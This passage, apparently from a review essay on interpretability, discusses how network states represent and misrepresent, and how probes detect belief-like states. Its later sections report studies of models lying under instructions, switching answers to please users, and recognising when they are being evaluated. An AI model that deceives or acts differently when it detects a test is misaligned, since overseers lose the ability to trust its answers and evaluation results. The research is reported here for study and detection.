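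Engineers do not know what most of a network's hidden states do, but a state can still have a function if it contributes to something they intend the network to do. The abstract gives the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea. The minerals have the function of forming plates because that is how they contribute to what the Romans wanted. Likewise, if a chatbot answers geography questions partly because one of its internal states carries information about which state a city is in, then carrying that information is the internal state's function, and it misrepresents when it fails to do so.

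This account suits interpretability researchers, who usually study a model to predict or prevent failures in the tasks people use it for, which may differ from the tasks in its training. It also implies that identical states can differ in content. If one company uses a model to answer factual questions and another uses a copy to write fiction, a state in the first may misrepresent the date of a battle while the same state in the second is not an error. That may be acceptable for an artefact, since a stone can be a doorstop in one house and a paperweight in another. But it makes content a poor guide to what the two copies have in common, including how they will respond to the same intervention.

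The account also explains little about states that serve no one's purposes. Suppose a model has learned to detect that a question comes from a well-known test, because this helped it get higher ratings in training. Detecting this doesn't help it answer users' questions, so the state has no deployment function. The state does have a function under a theory based on training, and a researcher would need to mention the state to explain the model's high test scores.

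A defender of training history can add that use alone doesn't explain how a system came to be as it is. Discovering that a pre-trained model is good at trivia, for example, doesn't explain why its states are suited to trivia. But a state can have both a function from training, which explains why it is there, and a function from deployment, which determines when it has failed its users.

### A mixed meaning or a mistake

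Functions matter in practice because researchers often find states that respond to more than one kind of thing. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, Wentworth and Petersen consider a network that removes noise from images. One of its states usually occurs when the image contains a horse, but it also occurs when the image contains a cow at night. The state might mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it might mean "horse or cow at night" and always be right.

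Suppose a state occurs in response to 90 horses and ten cows. If it means "horse", it is wrong ten times, and if it means "horse or cow", it is never wrong. Probes and collections of top-activating inputs can't distinguish these interpretations, because the state occurs on the same inputs under both. This is Fodor's disjunction problem, so some of the neurons that researchers describe as having several unrelated meanings may have one meaning and a tendency to err. Wentworth and Petersen suggest looking at what training optimised the state to do, although Wentworth is not convinced that this is the right solution.

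One reader replied that any mistake will show in the predictions the state leads to. Someone who points a torch at the animal, confidently expecting a horse, and sees a cow was wrong, but someone who expected brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability was not. The network's predictions show in how it completes the image. If it always fills in a mane, later layers are using the state as a sign of a horse, which on a consumer-based theory is a reason to say that the state means "horse".

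The reply works best for a network that has not yet adjusted to its own errors. Suppose the network fills in a mane with strength *p*, where the right value is 1 for a horse and 0 for a cow. Over the 100 images, the average gradient of the squared error is 2(*p* − 0.9). At *p* = 1 the gradient is 0.2, so training lowers *p* until it reaches 0.9. The network then fills in a slightly faint mane on every animal. We would expect this whether the state meant "horse or cow at night" and later layers had adjusted to the proportions, or it meant "horse" and later layers treated it as 90 per cent reliable.

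If the training images included no cows at night, the network will fill in a full mane when it is first shown one, because nothing in training taught it to hedge. A theory based on past selection can count this as an error, since the state survived training because horses were present, and cows at night contributed nothing to its survival. Another reader thought such a theory could not, because nothing had ever selected against responding to cows at night. That reader preferred to ask what future selection would correct, which is close to Buckner's theory.

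A researcher should rule out two other possibilities before calling the state mixed or mistaken. The fault may lie in the researcher's tool, since a sparse autoencoder can produce a feature that responds to cows when the network's own state does not. Or later layers may correct the mistake, so that the network as a whole always distinguishes the two animals.

More generally, training can leave a state's errors in place if other states correct for them. Suppose that state A is 1 for horses and for submarines, that state B is −1 for submarines, that both are otherwise 0, and that the network adds them to decide whether there is a horse. The network is always right, so the gradients on both states are 0, and training will never turn A into a state for horses alone. Demski makes a related point about language, that to learn the answer to a question, we want someone to have optimised that answer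 for accuracy, not the whole set of possible answers together. Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's states together, so it can give the sum of A and B the function of indicating horses without giving that function to A.

A researcher could test methods for telling errors from mixtures by training small networks in which the answer is known. One of the post's readers proposes networks that do best if they contain an imperfect detector, for example because training penalises a missed horse much more than a false alarm. Such a detector would respond to many cows for the same reason that a cautious vervet would give eagle calls at clouds. A method that described it as a detector of horses and cows would fail the test.

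Even a good method may give answers that are hard to put into words. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that networks have very different histories from ours, and that their states may group things in ways that match no human concept. The V shape that Cammarata proposes for the neuron for cats and cars is a mild example, because people have a word for it. Where there is no such word, a researcher may find that several familiar things activate a state and conclude that its meaning is mixed, when the network uses it for a single property those things share.

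## Belief-like and goal-like states in networks

A language model that has learned that Canberra is the capital of Australia will not always write "Canberra". It will if someone asks for the capital. If someone wants a plausible wrong answer for a quiz, it may write "Sydney", and it needs the same information to avoid giving the right answer. If someone wants to visit the Australian parliament, it may suggest a flight to Canberra without mentioning capitals. A state that carries this information resembles the belief about the umbrella in the closet, because its effect on behaviour depends on the model's other internal states.

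Researchers therefore can't interpret a belief-like state, which tracks how things are, without assuming something about the model's goal-like states, which determine what it tries to bring about. Suppose a model denies that Canberra is the capital. It may represent the claim as true and aim to mislead, or represent it as false and aim to answer honestly. If we reverse both the belief and the goal for every statement, we predict the same answers, as with the two states of the animal in the stream. The choice matters more here because it determines whether we take the model to be lying or mistaken.

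### Propositional interpretability

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls on researchers to find both belief-like and goal-like states. A propositional attitude is an attitude, such as belief or desire, to a proposition, something that can be true or false. Researchers need to identify the proposition as well as the active concepts, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether a model represents that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. They also need to identify the attitude, because a model that represents a war as having broken out is very different from one that has the war as a goal.

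Chalmers uses a broad notion of attitude to avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds. It covers even a thermostat, which represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. The long-term challenge is "thought logging", or building a system that lists another system's attitudes as they change. A sample log from a chess game contains the goal of winning, a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. No log could be complete, because anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so a log would have to include only the attitudes that are active or most important.

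The queen's move alone would fit another log equally well, one with the goal of losing and a credence of 0.8 that the move will lose. Researchers therefore also need evidence from inside the model. Chalmers thinks a theory of content will probably have to cover both what a state carries information about and how the system uses it. Current methods mostly rely on one or the other.

| Method | What researchers do | What it offers | Main weaknesses, according to Chalmers |
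|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Corrupt part of the input, then restore internal states to see which bring back the answer | Locates a state behind one fact | Handles one chosen fact at a time, and the results are fragile |
| Probes | Train a classifier on the model's activations | Can test for whole propositions | Need examples whose truth is already known |
| Sparse autoencoders | Separate activations into features | Can turn up contents nobody had thought of | Find concepts more readily than propositions |
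| Chain of thought | Read the reasoning the model writes out | Gives propositions in words, sometimes with goals | Often leaves out or misreports the real process |

With the help of causal tracing, researchers have edited a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advises people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A belief that the tower is in Rome should lead the model to do both.

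Goals are harder to find than beliefs with any of these methods. To train a probe for a goal, researchers need examples in which they already know the model's goal. A sparse autoencoder may have a feature that is active when the model flatters people, but Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy, let alone the goal of being sycophantic. Researchers have therefore concentrated on beliefs, and usually fix the goal by instructing the model to be honest or to lie.

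### Four standards for a belief-like state

Many of these researchers look for a truth direction, a direction in a model's activations that separates statements it represents as true from those it represents as false. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for such a representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

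- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it gives consistent verdicts on reworded, negated and combined statements.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject.
- Use: the model uses it as a belief in working out what to write.

A probe's accuracy is not enough to show that it detects truth, because other properties, such as being true and easy to check online, coincide with truth on any practical set of test statements. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that were right about more than 80 per cent of common facts. The probes' accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when negated sentences were included.

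The use standard, like Harding's, does not require any particular output. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs would help a model both to deceive and to inform, although it would behave quite differently in each case. A researcher could test this by flipping a model's state for "Canberra is the capital" from true to false. An honest model should then deny the claim, a model aiming to mislead should affirm it, and one planning a visit to the parliament might choose another airport.

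In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied a direction that we can assess by all four standards. They looked for truth directions in Llama 3.3 70B by training probes jointly on examples of lying and on five kinds of true and false statements: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical.

The accuracy of the first of these general directions ranged from 85 per cent on logical claims to 100 per cent on a test in which a model lies about insider trading.

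High scores on separate sets of statements do not establish coherence. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined this in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, using a simpler direction based on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking. In layers 4 to 10, the direction's AUROC was nearly 1 on the original sentences but close to 0 on sentences containing "not". A state that represented only whether a city and a country match would give this result. In the middle layers, the direction also worked for negated sentences, but it still transferred poorly to statements that require counting, such as how many of five cities are in Germany.

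Uniformity is more disputed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth directions from different tasks mostly pointed in very different directions and transferred poorly. But in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple facts did better on exam questions than probes trained on those questions. Ying and colleagues' probes for any one of the five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but not on two kinds of lying, where their AUROC was about 0.55. The general direction worked on everything in its training mix, so it meets the standard of uniformity for those subjects. But researchers want to use such a representation on new subjects, and Ying and colleagues warn that the direction may still miss new kinds of deception.

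They also explain some of the disagreement. An ordinary comparison of two directions counts thousands of dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. When they gave more weight to the dimensions that vary most, they could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (*R*² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary comparison).

The general direction had the worst result in a test of whether the model uses it. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed 1,024 factual questions, then measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces the ratio itself by about 7 per cent. These effects are small, and the questions tested only factual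 knowledge, but the results fit Ying and colleagues' suggestion that the general direction combines more specific ones, and that a researcher can read this combination although the model doesn't use it.

### Whether "true" survives a change of aim

If a direction represents truth, it should give the same verdict on a statement when the model has a reason to say the opposite. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, instructed models either to be truthful or to be deceptive and then asked whether statements were true. Llama 3.1 8B was right about 97 per cent of simple affirmative statements under the first instruction and 10 per cent under the second. (Mistral 7B was still right about 92 per cent, so it had mostly ignored the second instruction.)

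At each layer, Long and colleagues trained one probe under the honest instruction and another under the deceptive one, each to predict the answer its instruction called for. Both probes did well, and the researchers concluded that the model keeps the facts and reverses its answer in later layers. The probes can't establish this, because under a single instruction the truth and the required answer are either always the same or always opposite. A probe that predicts one therefore also predicts the other, with its sign reversed if they are opposite. Separating them requires training a probe under the honest instruction and testing it under the deceptive one. The probe should stay right if it tracks the truth and become wrong if it tracks the answer the model is about to give.

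Ying and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement would violate the user's expectations, and they labelled true statements as lies. Under this labelling, a probe that tracked only literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and a probe that tracked only whether the model was doing as the user expected would score near 1. The probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they did not cleanly track either property.

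The other kind of lying these probes failed on was sycophantic. The model answered science questions, then answered them again for users who claimed to be experts and preferred another answer. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But a model that defers to someone with a doctorate may now represent that person's answer as more likely to be right. If so, its belief-like state has changed, and a truth probe that did not flag a lie would be correct. This is the joint problem again, since either a new belief or an aim to please could explain the switch.

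Role-play gives clearer evidence that a model's words can change much more than its belief-like states. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play 15 characters from the past, such as Charles Darwin. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether. They measured how far training moved these statements' scores on a truth probe, using a scale on which false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They also made the model assert false claims, then tested whether it defended them when told that many experts disagree and whether it relied on them in later reasoning.

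| Training | Shift on the probe | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training, a deeper method | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment is a broad tendency to give harmful answers that can follow from narrow training, here on bad medical advice. (The probe shift in that row is for false claims about historical atrocities, and the other two figures cover a wider range of claims.)

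After ordinary fine-tuning, the model took on its character's identity 98 per cent of the time, but the probe's scores hardly changed and the model soon gave up the false claims. We would expect this if the training had changed a goal-like state but not the belief-like ones. After the other two kinds of training, the model behaved more as if it believed what it said. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probe may partly follow how plausible a statement sounds. Their figures suggest that it does. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after ordinary fine-tuning, so they must already have scored about 0.38 before it.

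### Lies that use the same words as honest answers

Deception is harder for a probe to detect when a lie and an honest answer are the same sentence. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) examined cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The denial is a lie if the model has shown elsewhere that it knows the answer, and honest if it doesn't know. In the data for Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of this kind. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.92, without using the model's activations.

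Al Zami and colleagues built "persona directions" by having models play deceptive and honest characters and taking the difference between the average activations for the two roles. They then tested these directions on 78 lies and 112 honest denials that all read "I do not know the answer." In Llama, the persona directions separated the lies from the honest denials no better than random directions did, because they had mostly reflected differences in wording.

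A second direction depended on what the model knew. Al Zami and colleagues wrote the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, then subtracted the average activations for one set from those for the other. The direction distinguished lies from identical honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in a fourth.

To tell a lie of this kind, the model must both know the answer and deny knowing it, so neither direction alone should be enough to detect the lie. The sum of the two scores ranked lies better than a standard trained probe at the same depth in all four models, though in one of them both methods were near chance. The trained probe did better than the sum on further transcripts that the UK AI Security Institute had labelled by what the models believed. At a threshold that flagged only 1 per cent of honest answers, all six detectors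 that Al Zami and colleagues compared caught fewer than half of the lies.

Other results suggest caution in interpreting successful lie probes. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly identified lies about science and history in a small model, but it may have learned the template used to produce them. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that detecting deception and controlling it do not always go together.

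### Representing a test

A model may also represent that it is being tested, which matters because developers use tests to predict how it will behave with real users. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported such awareness in their own models. In one case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

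A model that represents its situation as a test need not behave in any particular way. It may take more care if it aims to get a good grade, but its behaviour won't change if it would act the same way outside a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests. This fell to 13.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned a grader, and to 12.2 per cent when it described the situation as real. We therefore can't infer from a fall in compliance whether a model represents its situation as a test or as real.

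It is also hard to tell whether a model recognises a test or only the format in which tests are usually written. An early study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), found that simple probes distinguished test prompts from prompts typical of real use, but the two kinds of prompt can also differ in format. Nayan and colleagues asked models to judge whether prompts came from tests, including tests written like casual chats and real requests written like benchmark questions. The best model's AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.71 for the best on ordinary transcripts. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 0.64 to 0.49, which is no better than guessing, so it had mostly been recognising the format.

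A model's internal states can carry information that its own judgements miss. Nayan and colleagues report that probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on reworded prompts where the models' judgements fell below chance. Changing the states at several layers at once also affected three other tasks, while random changes did not.

Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap between what models represent and what they write. They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At its best layer, the probe distinguished test prompts from real conversations in all six models they studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to the test prompts contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the probe's score barely predicted which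 answers did. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions.

The weak correlation is only weak evidence against the probe, because a model can represent a test without having any reason to mention it. Heidari and colleagues also found that pushing activations towards the "evaluator" side made three models write more about being in a test, so the direction can affect what they write. The largest increases in two of the models were about 0.7 and 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 3. But the direction might represent only the concept of evaluation, not the proposition that this conversation is an evaluation. Researchers made Anthropic's model Claude talk obsessively about the Golden Gate Bridge by strengthening a feature for it, and that feature didn't have to represent any particular claim about the bridge.

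Activating the state while varying the model's aims would give better evidence. If the state represents "this is a test", activating it should make a model aiming for a good grade take more care, and make a model hiding a flaw hide it more thoroughly. A model asked directly whether it is in a test should say yes. The format of the prompt should make no difference.

Even then, "test" may combine two conditions that models treat differently: someone will judge the answer, and the answer will have no real consequences. In Nayan and colleagues' experiment, mentioning a grader made models less willing to comply on average, but calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance with harmful requests by 30 percentage points. A spot check on a real customer's conversation meets only the first condition, so researchers could use prompts about spot checks to find out which condition a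 state represents.
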